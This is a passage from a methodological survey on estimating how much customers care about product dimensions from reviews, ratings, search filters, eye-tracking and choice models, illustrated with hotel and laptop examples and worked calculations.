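An unhappy review therefore moves weight towards the dimension with the worst score, and a happy one moves it towards the dimension with the best. This makes sense if the guest adds up her scores, because someone who gives four stars to a dirty hotel presumably doesn't mind dirt much. But anything else that lowers the stars has the same effect. She may have been angry about a refund, which isn't one of the dimensions, or the bathroom may have been so filthy that the location no longer mattered. The model can account for the lost stars only by raising the weight of cleanliness or by treating them as error.

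Penalty-reward contrast analysis partly addresses this problem by estimating separate effects for poor and excellent scores on each dimension. If a dirty room lowers a hotel's rating by 1.5 stars and a spotless one raises it by only 0.2, cleanliness is a basic requirement, and an analyst can report both numbers instead of a single weight that changes with the hotel. *Multi-criteria Ratings for Recommender Systems* applied this analysis to TripAdvisor ratings and found significant differences between groups of users. The analysis needs enough guests who gave scores at both ends of the scale, and they may be hard to find for a dimension like fire safety.

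### What moves reviewers to write

Counting mentions is a simpler alternative to estimating weights from the stars. The strongest evidence against it comes from Chakraborty, Kim and Sudhir (2019), who studied restaurant reviews on Yelp in *Attribute Sentiment Scoring With Online Text Reviews*. They wanted to score each dimension from the text, but most reviewers skip some dimensions, so they also modelled why people stay silent. They identified three groups of reviewers: those who seek status, those who want to help others or to have a voice, and those who need to vent or to praise. They concluded that reviewers write to inform and to vent or praise, and that a dimension's importance doesn't determine what they write about.

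In the mention formula, the wish to inform corresponds to a comment's usefulness to its audience, and venting and praise correspond roughly to the deviation from what the guest expected. If Chakraborty and colleagues are right, the weight drops out and only the size of the deviation remains. A ranking of dimensions by mentions would then show what surprised people and what they thought others should know. Comparing groups wouldn't reveal priorities either, because if business travellers mentioned the same noise more often than families did, they might just be more willing to complain.

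That conclusion may be too strong outside Yelp. It depends on a structural model, in which the researchers specified how motives could lead to ratings and comments and then estimated the strength of each motive. Importance and venting are also hard to separate, because people seldom vent about things they don't care about. A diner who is furious about a cold steak probably cares about food, so some of what looks like an effect of her anger could be an effect of how much food matters to her. Still, given this finding, anyone who infers priorities from mention counts alone has to show that the inference is sound.

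Other reviews show similar signs that people write about what surprises them. *A Retail-Corpus for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis with Large Language Models* (2025) describes 10,814 reviews of shops in nine European countries, which cover an average of 1.6 dimensions each. Neutral comments are rare, at a little over 8 percent even in the category where they are most common. Customers seem to have left out things that were much as they expected. Returns are the only category in which most comments are negative, perhaps because few people praise a shop for accepting a return.

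How often a topic comes up also depends on which reviews the analyst collects. In the same reviews, service appears 6,065 times and online shopping only 51 times, but the researchers collected reviews of physical shops, so these counts can't show how much customers care about online shopping.

*Does brand type affect what consumers discuss?* argues that buyers of cheaper brands discuss more product dimensions per review than buyers of premium brands, and that the difference depends on when they write and whether the review is favourable. Battery life might therefore appear in more reviews of a cheaper brand simply because its reviewers mention more dimensions overall.

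Reviewers' silence about a dimension also distorts its score. Chakraborty and colleagues used their model to estimate what silent reviewers thought, and the corrections changed restaurants' ratings enough to matter to managers. An earlier version of *Attribute Sentiment Scoring With Online Text Reviews* found that accounting for silence had an especially large effect on dimensions that reviewers often leave out. The comments on a rarely mentioned dimension may therefore be a poor guide to both what most customers thought of it and how much they cared about it.

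### Reviews against other measures of weight

*Automated inference of product attributes and their importance from user-generated content* (Roelen-Blasberg, Habel and Klarmann, 2023) is the broadest comparison of reviews with traditional research. The researchers inferred the importance of product attributes from almost a million reviews in 52 product categories, then ran conjoint and satisfaction driver analyses for the same categories. Agreement between the methods varied widely by category. It seemed to be better for products that buyers can judge without using them, for products bought for pleasure, and where customers readily post reviews, though the researchers call these patterns exploratory. Many people stay in hotels for pleasure and guests do review them, but they can't fully judge a hotel before staying there, so an analyst would have to check the agreement for hotels instead of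 assuming it.

In an experiment with AI models that choose hotels, *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) compared how often the models cited each dimension in their reasons with how much it affected their choices. The rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.59 to 0.85 across models, with a median of about 0.69. Yet one model mentioned the hotel's brand in 55 percent of its reasons, while brand accounted for only 2 percent of the total importance across the models. The number of reviews accounted for 9.4 percent but seldom appeared in the reasons. These results are weak evidence about human guests because they come from machines, but they show that a fairly high overall correlation can hide large errors about single dimensions.

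Analysts can also use language models to imitate the reviewers. *Your Reviews Replicate You* (2026) built 200 simulated customers from reviews and had them make 3,200 choices between pairs of computer monitors. Panel type accounted for 32.9 percent of the total importance, resolution for 29.2 percent and aspect ratio for 1.4 percent. This method produces weights even for dimensions that a customer never mentioned, but the model may base those weights on what people in general say about monitors. The most useful test would be to give the real reviewers the same choices and check whether each reviewer's weights match those of their simulated copy.

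Reviews and stated weights can also agree because reviews change what readers consider important. Liu and Karahanna (2017), in *The Dark Side of Reviews*, asked 52 students to help choose a camera for a friend's grandfather, who was in his 60s, had poor eyesight and was not good with technology. Four of the camera's eight features, such as autofocus, were relevant to him. The other four, such as manual mode, mattered mainly to advanced photographers. Each student read ten reviews, in which some features came up ten times and others only twice, and then divided 100 points among the features that mattered.

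Features mentioned in all ten reviews received about 17 more points than those mentioned in two, after allowing for other influences. The amount of text explained 36 percent of the variation in points, and relevance to the grandfather explained 0.2 percent. A similar group who read only a short description of each feature gave far more points to the relevant ones. In a second experiment with 99 students, some could earn up to $15 for evaluating the camera accurately. Relevance then had a statistically significant effect but still explained only about 1 percent of the variation, compared with 39 percent for the amount of text.

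The students were judging for someone else and knew little about cameras, so people with settled preferences would probably be harder to sway. But the result creates a problem for validation. If an analyst finds that breakfast has a high mention rate and that guests also say breakfast is important, the guests may think so because they read the reviews. Earlier reviews could influence later reviewers in the same way. The analyst could partly avoid the problem by measuring weights among people who haven't read any reviews of the hotel.

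Liu and Karahanna also searched the reviews of the most-reviewed digital SLR camera on Amazon and found that fewer than 2 percent stated which features were important. Analysts who want to know how much weight a reviewer gives each feature therefore nearly always have to infer it.

Mention counts still have some uses. They can reveal dimensions that a researcher would not have thought to include in a conjoint experiment. They can also alert a hotel to a fault, since a sudden rise in comments about damp probably means rooms have become damp. If a hotel's records show which guests had a broken shower and which had a broken television, the hotel can compare how often each group complains. The result still depends on how bad each fault was and how easily guests could describe it.

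### Who reviews, and which scores they skip

Omissions are somewhat easier to interpret in optional ratings than in written reviews, because the site's list reminds the guest of each dimension and giving stars takes less effort than writing a sentence. If she still leaves breakfast blank, an analyst might conclude that she doesn't care about it.

The guest may instead have skipped the breakfast rating because the breakfast was neither good nor bad. Statisticians call data "missing at random" if the chance that a value is missing depends only on things the analyst can observe. Suppose business travellers often skip the breakfast rating and the site records the purpose of each trip. The analyst can then compare business travellers with one another and correct for the difference. But if guests skip the rating because their breakfast was mediocre, the chance of a blank depends on the missing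 score itself, and the analyst can't work out from the remaining scores how many mediocre breakfasts there were.

In *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012) tested this with users of Yahoo's internet radio service, who could rate the songs they heard. They asked 5,400 users how their opinion of a song affected how often they rated it.

| Opinion of the song | Users who said they rate such songs "very often" |
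|---|---|
| Hate | 77.6% |
| Don't like | 64.2% |
| Neutral | 36.5% |
| Like | 72.6% |
| Love | 93.9% |

When asked, 64.85 percent of users said their preferences affected whether they rated a song. The researchers then had each user rate ten songs chosen at random. Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer for these songs than for songs people had chosen to rate. Users could influence which songs the station played, so part of this gap came from which songs they heard, not from which of those they chose to rate. The gap is unlikely to be due to users applying the scale differently, because when someone had rated the same song both ways, the two ratings mostly agreed. A model that allowed the chance of a missing rating to depend on what the rating would have been also made better predictions for the random songs.

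Radio listeners choose which songs to rate, whereas hotel guests choose which dimensions of one hotel to rate. Listeners also benefit from rating, because it changes what the station plays. But if guests behave similarly, the dimensions they leave blank are weak evidence of how much weight they give each one. Suppose every guest gives cleanliness and breakfast the same weight, and rates each with a probability of 80 percent if it was bad, 35 percent if it was ordinary and 95 percent if it was excellent.

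| Dimension | Bad | Ordinary | Excellent | Guests who rate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanliness | 5% | 75% | 20% | 49% |
| Breakfast | 25% | 25% | 50% | 76% |

A hotel's breakfast may get far more ratings than other dimensions only because fewer breakfasts were ordinary. To check, the hotel could ask a random sample of guests to rate every dimension and compare their scores with the voluntary ones.

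Analysts sometimes avoid blank ratings by keeping only the guests who rated everything, but this creates another bias. In *How does the number of attribute ratings affect a product's overall rating?*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues studied TripAdvisor hotel reviews and ran a randomised experiment. They found that people who rated more dimensions tended to give higher and less extreme overall ratings. A regression on complete ratings would therefore overrepresent satisfied guests and could miss how much a serious failure lowers the overall rating.

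Many guests leave no rating. *Ask More, Hear Less* (2026) summarises research showing that reviews on most platforms cluster at the positive end of the scale and that the average rating is a biased measure of quality, because reviewers select themselves. Early buyers also differ from later ones, and earlier reviews affect who buys and reviews next. When a site asks for reviews, offering financial incentives produces more of them, while appealing to social norms produces longer ones. Longer reviews have room for more dimensions, so such an appeal could raise the mention rate of nearly every dimension without changing anyone's priorities.

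Suppose a hotel has 900 satisfied guests and 100 dissatisfied ones, and noise bothered 5 percent of the satisfied guests and half of the dissatisfied ones. Noise therefore bothered 95 guests, or 9.5 percent. If 60 percent of the satisfied guests but only 20 percent of the dissatisfied ones write a review, 96 percent of the 560 reviews will come from satisfied guests. If every reviewer who was bothered by noise mentions it, noise will appear in 37 reviews, or 6.6 percent, which understates the share of guests it bothered. If dissatisfied guests were more likely to write reviews than satisfied ones, the reviews would overstate that share.

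Counting missing reviews can sometimes help correct for bias in the posted ones. Dellarocas and Wood (2008), in *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, studied eBay, where the buyer and the seller could each report on a sale and more than 99 percent of feedback was positive. They used the number of sales in which one or both sides left no feedback to estimate how often each outcome went unreported. Their results suggest that satisfied traders were more likely to post, so trading was riskier than the feedback implied. A hotel analyst usually has only the guest's side, but could at least use booking records to count the guests who left no review.

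### Search filters as weights

Shoppers use filters before they buy, so filter data don't depend on who writes a review afterwards. *UNDR* (Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues, 2023) used filters to rank laptops in an online shop. The researchers asked 277 people to imagine that their computer had broken and to set filters for a new laptop on ten dimensions, choosing "any" for those that weren't important to them. Each dimension's weight was the share of people who chose something other than "any".

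| Dimension | Weight | Dimension | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.91 | Hard drive size | 0.80 |
| Memory (RAM) | 0.88 | Brand | 0.72 |
| Operating system | 0.87 | Processor speed | 0.68 |
| Battery life | 0.86 | Processor cores | 0.55 |
| Screen size | 0.85 | Processor brand | 0.49 |

The ranking multiplies each weight by the popularity of the laptop's level on that dimension and adds up the results. A 14.9-inch screen, for example, falls in a popular range and scores 0.85 × 0.40 = 0.34.

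Papenmeier and colleagues assume that the more often people use a filter, the more important that dimension is to them. In their survey this is partly true by design, because the instructions told people to choose "any" for unimportant dimensions. Each person's answers are therefore stated weights with only two levels, important or not. Like a mention rate, a dimension's overall weight measures how many people consider it important, not how much they care about it. The overall weights are also very even. Rescaled to add up to 1, they range from 0.06 for processor brand to 0.12 for price, so the most popular dimension has less than twice the weight of the least popular.

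The researchers tested the ranking with 59 other people, who saw the top five laptops from this method and the top five by average customer rating. The first list scored higher for fitting their needs (4.0 compared with 3.5 on a five-point scale), and 39 of the 59 said they would first visit the shop showing that list. This supports the ranking as a whole, but not necessarily the weights. The customer-rating list ignored what people had asked for, so the new method could have scored higher just by showing laptops with popular features. A fairer test of the weights would compare this method with a version that uses equal weights. The weights are so even that the two lists would probably be similar.

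As another rough check, we can compare the filter weights with the participants' explanations. When asked why their chosen shop fitted their needs best, 37 mentioned price, 15 hard drive size, 5 memory, 4 the processor, 4 brand, 3 battery life and 1 screen size. If we use processor speed to represent the processor, the rank correlation between these seven counts and the filter weights is about 0.34, or about −0.06 without price. Screen size is the clearest mismatch, since 85 percent set a filter for it but only one person gave it as a reason.

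The filter weights may still be right despite this. Different people supplied the two sets of data, and seven dimensions are very few for a correlation. The explanations also concerned the difference between two particular lists, so nobody had a reason to mention screens if both lists had suitable ones. The filters may have measured something closer to relevance, while the explanations measured determinance. Both measures put price first, but they don't support a common ranking of the rest.

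A second experiment with 144 people tested whether rankings would fit better if they used different weights for different users. The researchers made one ranking from the answers of people who used laptops only for basic tasks, and another from people who also used them for tasks such as software development or high-level gaming. Neither ranking fitted its intended users significantly better than the general ranking had fitted people in the first experiment. Basic users did find the advanced ranking a worse fit than the basic one, so the filters captured some difference in needs. But each ranking combined weights with preferred levels, and basic users may have wanted cheaper laptops without giving price more weight.

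Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that shops could collect the same data from their logs. Inferring weights from logs would be riskier, because real shoppers aren't told to choose "any" when a dimension is unimportant. A hotel guest may leave the cleanliness filter unset because every hotel on the first page looks clean, or because she doesn't know what score to ask for. She may also set a filter because it is at the top of the page.

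A filter also differs from a weight in that it allows no trade-offs. If she ticks "free parking", the site removes every hotel without it, however quiet or cheap. She may be unable to do without parking, or she may only have wanted a shorter list. All the remaining hotels have free parking, so it can't affect her choice among them, and an analyst who derives weights from that choice alone will find no weight for parking. To learn how much she would give up for parking, the analyst would have to offer her a cheaper hotel without it.

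## Information search and gaze

A guest comparing hotels looks up some facts, skips others, and spends longer on some than others. A researcher who records this collects evidence about her priorities before the stay, so later problems with the room can't affect it. If she spends most of her time on prices and never looks at the breakfast, price probably matters more to her. But she may also spend longer on prices because the site prints them in large type in the middle of the page, or because they are so close that she has to read them twice.

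### How researchers record attention

The oldest method is the information board. The researcher writes each fact about each hotel on a card and lays the cards face down in a grid, with a row for each dimension and a column for each hotel. The guest turns over as many cards as she likes before choosing. Mouselab, a computer version from the 1980s, reveals each fact when she moves the mouse over it and records how long she keeps it visible. Moving a mouse takes more effort than moving the eyes, so people may check fewer facts than they would on an ordinary page.

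An eye tracker avoids this problem. Its camera follows her eyes and records each fixation, a moment when they rest on one spot. The researcher draws a box around each fact on the screen and adds up the fixations inside it. Pärnamets, Johansson and colleagues (2015) write in *How information availability interacts with visual attention during judgment and decision tasks* that researchers adopted eye trackers as soon as they could afford them but kept the same basic experimental design.

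The simplest way to turn such a record into weights is to use each dimension's share of looking time. If she spends 12 seconds on price, 6 on quiet and 2 on breakfast, the estimated weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. This assumes that every fact takes equally long to read and that she looks at each dimension in proportion to how much she cares about it.

The order of her looks shows how she compares the hotels. Researchers often summarise it with a search index:

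index = (moves within an option − moves within a dimension) ÷ (sum of the two)

An index of 1 means she studied one hotel at a time, and −1 means she compared the hotels on one dimension before moving to the next. Fisher (2021), in *A multiattribute attentional drift diffusion model*, tracked people's eyes as they chose between pairs of snacks. Half of their eye movements stayed within an option and 39.4 percent stayed within a dimension, which gives an index of about 0.12. For more complex choices, *Overt visual attention in the formation of preference* concludes that people form preferences mainly by comparing two options on one dimension at a time. Someone who reads everything about one hotel before moving to the next will look at dimensions she doesn't care about, so her looking time is probably weaker evidence of her priorities.

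### How closely looking time follows weight

*Attention and choice* (Orquin and Mueller Loose, 2013) compared eye-movement studies with the predictions of four kinds of decision theory, ranging from fully rational choice to the gradual accumulation of evidence. Most of the theories got some predictions right, but none adequately explained the role of attention. *The visual environment and attention in decision making* (Orquin, Lahm and Stojić, 2021) combined 122 results to measure what draws people's eyes when they choose.

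| Influence on attention | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Central position | 0.43 |
| Preference for the option or dimension | 0.36 |
| Larger size | 0.35 |
| Task instructions | 0.35 |
| Fewer competing items | 0.24 |
| Visual salience | 0.13 |

Layout therefore affects gaze about as much as preferences do. The figure for preferences combines two effects, because people may look longer at a hotel they like or at a dimension they care about. The supplement, *Additional Information and Results for Orquin, Lahm, and Stojić (2021)*, separates them. For dimensions alone, the average correlation was 0.31 (95 percent confidence interval 0.14 to 0.47), based on 17 results from 2,033 participants.

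A correlation of 0.31 explains about 10 percent of the variation. Suppose the weight guests give breakfast had this correlation with the time they spend looking at it, and both followed a bell curve. A guest who looked at breakfast longer than most would then have about a 60 percent chance of also caring about it more than most, compared with 50 percent by chance.

The correlations behind this average vary widely between studies. Three of the 17 lie between 0.78 and 0.93, all from a 2016 article by Meißner and colleagues, who tracked people's eyes during conjoint experiments. The other 14 are all below 0.4 and average only 0.19. These are the original correlations, whereas the overall figure of 0.31 includes a correction for the inaccuracy of eye trackers. Some trackers are off by more than a degree, which is about a centimetre at 60 centimetres from the screen, enough to attribute a look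 at one line to the line above. Orquin and colleagues also found that publication bias mainly affected the results on cognitive influences such as preferences, so the true average may be lower still.

Practice may explain some of these differences. In *Learning affects top down and bottom up modulation of eye movements* (Orquin, Bagger and Mueller Loose, 2013), people made similar decisions repeatedly, and with practice their gaze depended more on how useful the information was and less on how it was presented. Participants in a conjoint experiment see the same grid many times, whereas most guests book hotels only occasionally and on sites with different layouts. If a booking site tracked gaze, the correlation should therefore be closer to 0.2 than to 0.9.

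Gaze may also reflect how hard a choice is. In *Eye Movements in Risky Choice*, Stewart, Hermens and Matthews recorded people's eye movements as they chose between gambles and found very little systematic variation from one choice to another. One exception was that people made more eye movements when the gambles were similar. If two hotels cost nearly the same, a guest may spend a long time looking at the prices even though price hardly affects her decision.

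### Whether looking at a dimension gives it more weight

A guest choosing a place to stay online may look at breakfast because she cares about it, or she may care more about it at that moment because she is looking at it. The site's layout could also draw her eyes to breakfast, regardless of how much she values it. Economists and psychologists sometimes call attention "top-down" when it follows a person's goals and "bottom-up" when it follows the context. Engelmann, Hirmas and van der Weele (2021), in *Top-Down or Bottom-Up?*, write that researchers still know little about the relative importance of the two, and propose a choice model that separates them.

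The attentional drift-diffusion model, which Krajbich and colleagues introduced in 2010, describes how looking could affect a choice. A person choosing between hotels A and B keeps a running tally. Every moment adds a little evidence for one hotel or the other, along with random noise, and she chooses A if the tally reaches 1 and B if it reaches −1. While she looks at A, the tally changes on average in proportion to

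value of A − θ × value of B

While she looks at B, the tally changes in proportion to θ × value of A − value of B, where θ, between 0 and 1, is the share of a hotel's value that she takes into account while looking at the other hotel. If θ is 1, where she looks makes no difference. If θ is 0.6 and both hotels are worth 4.5 to her, each moment on A moves the tally up by 1.8 and each moment on B moves it down by 1.8. If she spends 60 percent of her time on A, the average change is 0.36 in A's favour, so she will probably choose A even though she likes the two equally.

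Fisher extended the model to dimensions by adding a second discount, δ, for the dimension she isn't looking at. While she looks at how quiet hotel A is, the tally changes in proportion to

(quiet of A + δ × breakfast of A) − θ × (quiet of B + δ × breakfast of B)

where "quiet" and "breakfast" mean the value she gets from each. Suppose, using the numbers in Fisher's own example, that A is worth 2 for quiet and 2.5 for breakfast, while B is worth 3 for quiet and 1.5 for breakfast. With θ at 0.6 and δ at 0.8, the changes are as follows.

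| She looks at | Change in favour of A |
|---|---|
| Quiet, hotel A | 1.48 |
| Quiet, hotel B | −1.80 |
| Breakfast, hotel A | 1.76 |
| Breakfast, hotel B | −1.44 |

If she divides her time equally between the hotels but looks only at quiet, the tally moves by an average of 0.16 towards B, the quieter one. If she looks only at breakfast, it moves by 0.16 towards A. A site could therefore influence her choice by making one dimension easier to see.

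Fisher estimated these values of θ and δ. In the experiment, 34 students who had fasted for four hours made 300 choices between bundles of two foods, one they liked and one they disliked. They then had to eat at least three bites of each food in a bundle they had chosen. Fisher fitted the model to half of the choices, and it predicted the other half fairly well.

The evidence for θ, the discount on the option a person isn't looking at, is much stronger than the evidence for δ, the discount on the dimension they aren't looking at. Adding θ raised the model's log-likelihood, a measure of fit, by 312 points, and adding δ raised it by a further 17, which was still statistically significant. When Fisher estimated the discounts separately for each participant, everyone discounted the option they weren't looking at, but only 74 percent discounted the dimension. In 2023, Yang and Krajbich fitted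 a similar model to five sets of eye-tracking data and also found that people discounted options more than dimensions. People looked more at the dimensions they gave more weight to, so gaze and weight seem to influence each other.

Fisher's estimate of δ implies a limit on how much looking can change a weight. If the guest divides her time equally between the hotels and spends a share s of it on quiet, quiet counts for s + δ(1 − s) of its full weight. If she spends 70 percent of her time on quiet and the rest on breakfast, quiet counts for 0.94 of its full weight and breakfast for 0.86. Looking therefore raises the weight of quiet relative to breakfast by about 9 percent. Even if she never looked at breakfast, the increase would be only 25 percent. An analyst who used shares of looking time as weights would conclude that quiet mattered 2.3 times as much as breakfast, although the guest might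 have given them the same weight before she looked. That ratio would match the weights she used only if δ were 0, meaning that she ignored whatever she wasn't looking at. A few of Fisher's participants may have done this, since the individual estimates ranged from 0 to 1.

Gaze during a choice can also result from the decision. Pärnamets and colleagues describe the gaze-cascade effect, in which people look more and more at the option they are about to choose, which makes gaze useful for predicting choices. Wu, Tsaryk and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Preference Detection using Eye Movement Cascade and Multilayer Combinatorial Fusion*, predicted which of two faces people would find more attractive, using measures such as how long they looked at each face in the last fifth of a second. Their best method was right for 65 of the 70 trials that it ranked highest. But on a hotel site, such a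 cascade would show which hotel the guest was about to book without showing which of its qualities had persuaded her.

To test whether looking affects choice, researchers have to control where people look. Bhatnagar and Orquin (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis On the Effect of Visual Attention on Choice*, combined 18 articles that did this and found an overall effect of 53.32 percent, where 50 percent would mean no effect. The 2022 journal version reports that controlling only where people look first made no detectable difference, and it found a small degree of publication bias. Looking therefore does affect choice, but much less than the ordinary correlation between gaze and choice (0.59 in the analysis by Orquin, Lahm and Stojić) might suggest.

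These experiments mostly concern attention to whole options, but in Fisher's second study, controlling attention to individual features changed people's choices. This is direct evidence that looking at a feature can affect how much weight people give it.

The effect may depend on how much a person already values what she sees. Neuroscience News' *What Are You Looking At?* (2018) reports that an analysis of six eye-tracking datasets found that looking at something amplifies its existing value and does little for things a person feels neutral about. Pleskac, Yu and colleagues, in *Attention Biases Preferential Choice by Enhancing an Option’s Value*, controlled what people looked at in two versions of a task. Where people looked affected their choices more when they stated a preference than when they made a similar judgement about what they saw. If dimensions work in the same way, a large photograph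 of the gym may persuade a guest who already likes to exercise, but it won't make an uninterested guest care about gyms.

An analyst therefore can't infer from looking time how much weight a guest gave each dimension before she opened the site. Looking time reflects that weight, but it also depends on the page layout and how closely matched the hotels were, and looking may itself have changed the weight she used. A dimension she looked at longer may have counted for more in this booking but count for less on a site that puts it at the bottom of the page.

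### Dimensions that people say they ignored

A conjoint experiment gives people a lot to read, and some simplify the task by ignoring a dimension entirely. Researchers call this non-attendance, and it is one reason an average weight can hide large differences between people.

Researchers can ask people which dimensions they ignored, either after each choice or at the end of the experiment, and set the weight of those dimensions to zero. The randomised design lets them check the answers. Suppose guests who say they ignored breakfast make 1,000 choices between two hotels whose other qualities vary at random. If they really ignored it, they should choose the hotel with the better breakfast about half the time. If they choose that hotel 54 percent of the time, which would rarely happen by chance, at least some of them must have taken breakfast into account.

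Studies have found that many people who say they ignored a dimension still respond to it. Hess and Hensher reported in 2010 that such people often gave the dimension some weight, though less than others did. A person who says "I ignored the breakfast" may mean that breakfast mattered only when it was terrible, or that she looked at it and then decided on price. An analyst who sets the weight to zero will then underestimate how much she cares about breakfast.

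The alternative is to infer non-attendance from the choices. The researcher fits a model with two groups, one that gives breakfast its usual weight and one that gives it none, and estimates the probability that each person belongs to the second. Suppose 30 percent of guests ignore breakfast and choose between otherwise similar hotels at random, while the rest choose the better breakfast 70 percent of the time. A guest makes ten such choices and picks the better breakfast five times. By Bayes' rule,

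odds that she ignored it = (0.3 ÷ 0.7) × (0.5¹⁰ ÷ (0.7⁵ × 0.3⁵)) ≈ 1.02

There is about a 51 percent chance that she ignored breakfast. She chose the better breakfast five times out of ten, as expected by chance, but ten choices are too few to tell whether she ignored it.

A model with only these two groups can also overestimate non-attendance, because a guest who cares a little about breakfast fits neither group. If her small weight is closer to zero than to the usual weight, the model will probably classify her as ignoring breakfast. Hess and colleagues made this point in *It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much* (2013). When they allowed weights to vary within the group that paid attention, the estimated share of people who ignored a dimension fell.

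Eye tracking offers a third kind of evidence, because someone who never looks at the breakfast can't respond to its level. But eye trackers make errors, and people can see a little from the corner of the eye. In a 2015 study of food labels, Balcombe and colleagues therefore estimated how much to reduce a dimension's weight when someone hadn't looked at it, allowing for anything from no reduction to a weight of zero. Even a weight of zero would describe only the choices in the experiment, because under Gabaix's theory of limited attention, a person may reasonably ignore a dimension she cares about if it hardly varies.

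### Inferring attention from choices

Economists have also tried to work out what people notice from their choices alone. Usually, if a guest books hotel A when hotel C is available, economists conclude that she prefers A to C. That doesn't follow if she never noticed C. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay showed in *Revealed Attention* (2012) that an analyst can still learn something about her preferences and her attention. They assume that removing an option she hasn't noticed doesn't change which others she notices.

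Suppose a traveler books hotel A when a site lists A, B and C, but books B when it lists only A and B. If she hadn't noticed C on the first list, removing it would have made no difference, so she must have noticed C and preferred A to it. If she then books C from a list of A, C and D, she must have overlooked A, since she prefers A to C.

This method depends on seeing a choice change when an option disappears. If she had booked A from both of the first two lists, the analyst couldn't tell whether she had rejected C or never noticed it. The method also covers only attention to whole hotels. She may have looked at all three without noticing that breakfast was extra.

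In *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes*, Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik (2026) apply a similar idea to dimensions. In their model, a guest ranks the hotels on each dimension and pays attention to each dimension with a separate probability. They prove that when choices are observed one dimension at a time, only one set of rankings and attention probabilities could have produced them.

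The main example from Basu Mallik and colleagues has three options and two dimensions, which could be three hotels compared on breakfast and quiet. A guest's attention is 0.6 for breakfast and 0.9 for quiet. Hotel X ranks first on breakfast and second on quiet, hotel Y ranks second on breakfast and first on quiet, and hotel Z ranks last on both. Basu Mallik and colleagues propose two rules for how the guest chooses.

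Under the multiplicative rule, a hotel gets credit only for ranking first on a dimension. The probability that she books a hotel is the product of one factor per dimension. If the hotel ranks first, the factor is the probability that she attends to the dimension. Otherwise, it is the probability that she ignores the dimension, divided equally among the hotels that aren't first. The chance that she books Y is then 0.9 × (0.4 ÷ 2) = 0.18, and the chance that she books X is 0.6 × (0.1 ÷ 2) = 0.03.

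The additive rule gives credit for every rank. With three hotels, the best on each dimension scores 3, the second 2 and the last 1. She multiplies each of a hotel's scores by her attention to that dimension, adds the results and divides by 12, the total of all scores on both dimensions. For Y, this gives (0.6 × 2 + 0.9 × 3) ÷ 12 = 0.325.

| She books | Multiplicative rule | Additive rule |
|---|---|---|
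| X | 3% | 30% |
| Y | 18% | 32.5% |
| Z | 1% | 12.5% |
| None | 78% | 25% |

The same attention produces very different choices under the two rules, so an analyst who saw only bookings from the full list would need to know which rule applied. Choices that involve one dimension are easier to interpret. Under either rule, if the site offers a single hotel and describes only its breakfast, the probability that the guest books it equals her attention to breakfast, 0.6. If the site then shows her two hotels and describes only their breakfasts, the one she books more often is the one she ranks higher. These pairs also distinguish the rules, because she always books one of the two under the multiplicative rule but books neither 40 percent of the time under the additive rule.

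Basu Mallik and colleagues point out that this is only a small part of all the choices their theory covers. Even so, with five hotels and seven dimensions, the analyst would need seven conditions with a single hotel and 70 with a pair. Estimating each probability to within about ten percentage points would take around 100 choices per condition, or 7,700 in total. Estimating attention alone, without the rankings, would take 700. One guest won't make that many bookings, so the analyst would have to pool guests and would learn only about the group. Testing either rule would require further choices that involve several dimensions.

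Basu Mallik and colleagues suggest that online shops often have suitable data because customers can filter products by attribute. That seems optimistic, because a guest who filters for free parking still sees the prices, photographs and reviews, so her booking is not based on parking alone. A researcher could obtain suitable data in an experiment by hiding all but one attribute.

The proof is sound, but the number it identifies may also be a mixture of attention and weight. The model has no separate weights, and under the additive rule the attention probabilities act exactly as weights would. Suppose a guest always notices the breakfast but cares so little about it that, when a hotel is described only by its breakfast, she books it 60 percent of the time. The model assigns her an attention of 0.6, just as it would if breakfast mattered to her but she often overlooked it. The model also assumes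 that she is equally likely to book a hotel offered on its own whether its breakfast is dreadful or excellent, which is easy to test and, for hotels, probably false.

### Adding looking time to a model of choices

Researchers can also use gaze to supplement choices. In *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 30 students to make 30 choices between pairs of real mobile phone contracts, which differed on six dimensions. They recorded how long each choice took and used an eye tracker to measure how long the students looked at each dimension.

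The researchers assume that people add up the values of the dimensions and usually choose the contract with the higher total. They also assume that a choice takes less time when the totals are further apart, and that people look at a dimension for less time when the two contracts differ more on it. In the best version of the model, the average looking time for dimension i is

exp(−c₁ × difference in value on i − c₂)

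where c₁ is how strongly the person responds to differences and c₂ adjusts for her usual speed. If c₁ is 2, she will look about two thirds as long at a dimension with a difference of 0.3 as at one with a difference of 0.1. The program starts by treating all possible sets of values as equally likely. It then gives more probability to those that would make the observed choices and times more likely.

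For each participant, the researchers fitted the model to 80 percent of the choices and predicted the rest, repeating this with 20 different splits. A model that used only choices correctly predicted about 71 percent of the held-out choices. Adding both response time and looking time raised this to 81.8 percent. Adding only looking time raised it to 77.9 percent in the best version of the model, but made no significant difference in two versions that assumed other distributions of looking times. The improvement is useful when a person has made only a couple of dozen choices, though the test was narrow, with 30 students and one kind of product.

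Better predictions don't prove that the weights are better. On average, participants looked longest at the monthly fee (4.4 seconds) and the data allowance (3.5 seconds), which the researchers identify as the two most influential dimensions. They looked at the initial deposit, the least important, for only 1.4 seconds. Participants therefore looked longer at dimensions with more weight, but in the model, longer looking indicates a smaller difference in value. Both can be true of the same student. She may look longer at the fee than at the deposit because she cares about it more, and look longer at the fee when two contracts cost nearly the same. But the model uses the same c₁ for all six dimensions, so her long looks at the fee may lower its estimate of how much differences in the fee matter to her. Jiang and colleagues didn't measure participants' weights in any other way, so they couldn't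 check for this.

Response time alone also improved accuracy in the best-performing version. This may be the more practical finding for a hotel, because an ordinary website log can record how long a guest took to choose but not where she looked.

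## Ease of judgement

A guest can tell right away that her bed was soft, but not whether the wiring behind it is safe. If guests mostly comment on what they find easy to judge, an analyst who ranks dimensions by mention rate will be ranking them by ease of judgement, and may mistake the result for how much guests care about each one.

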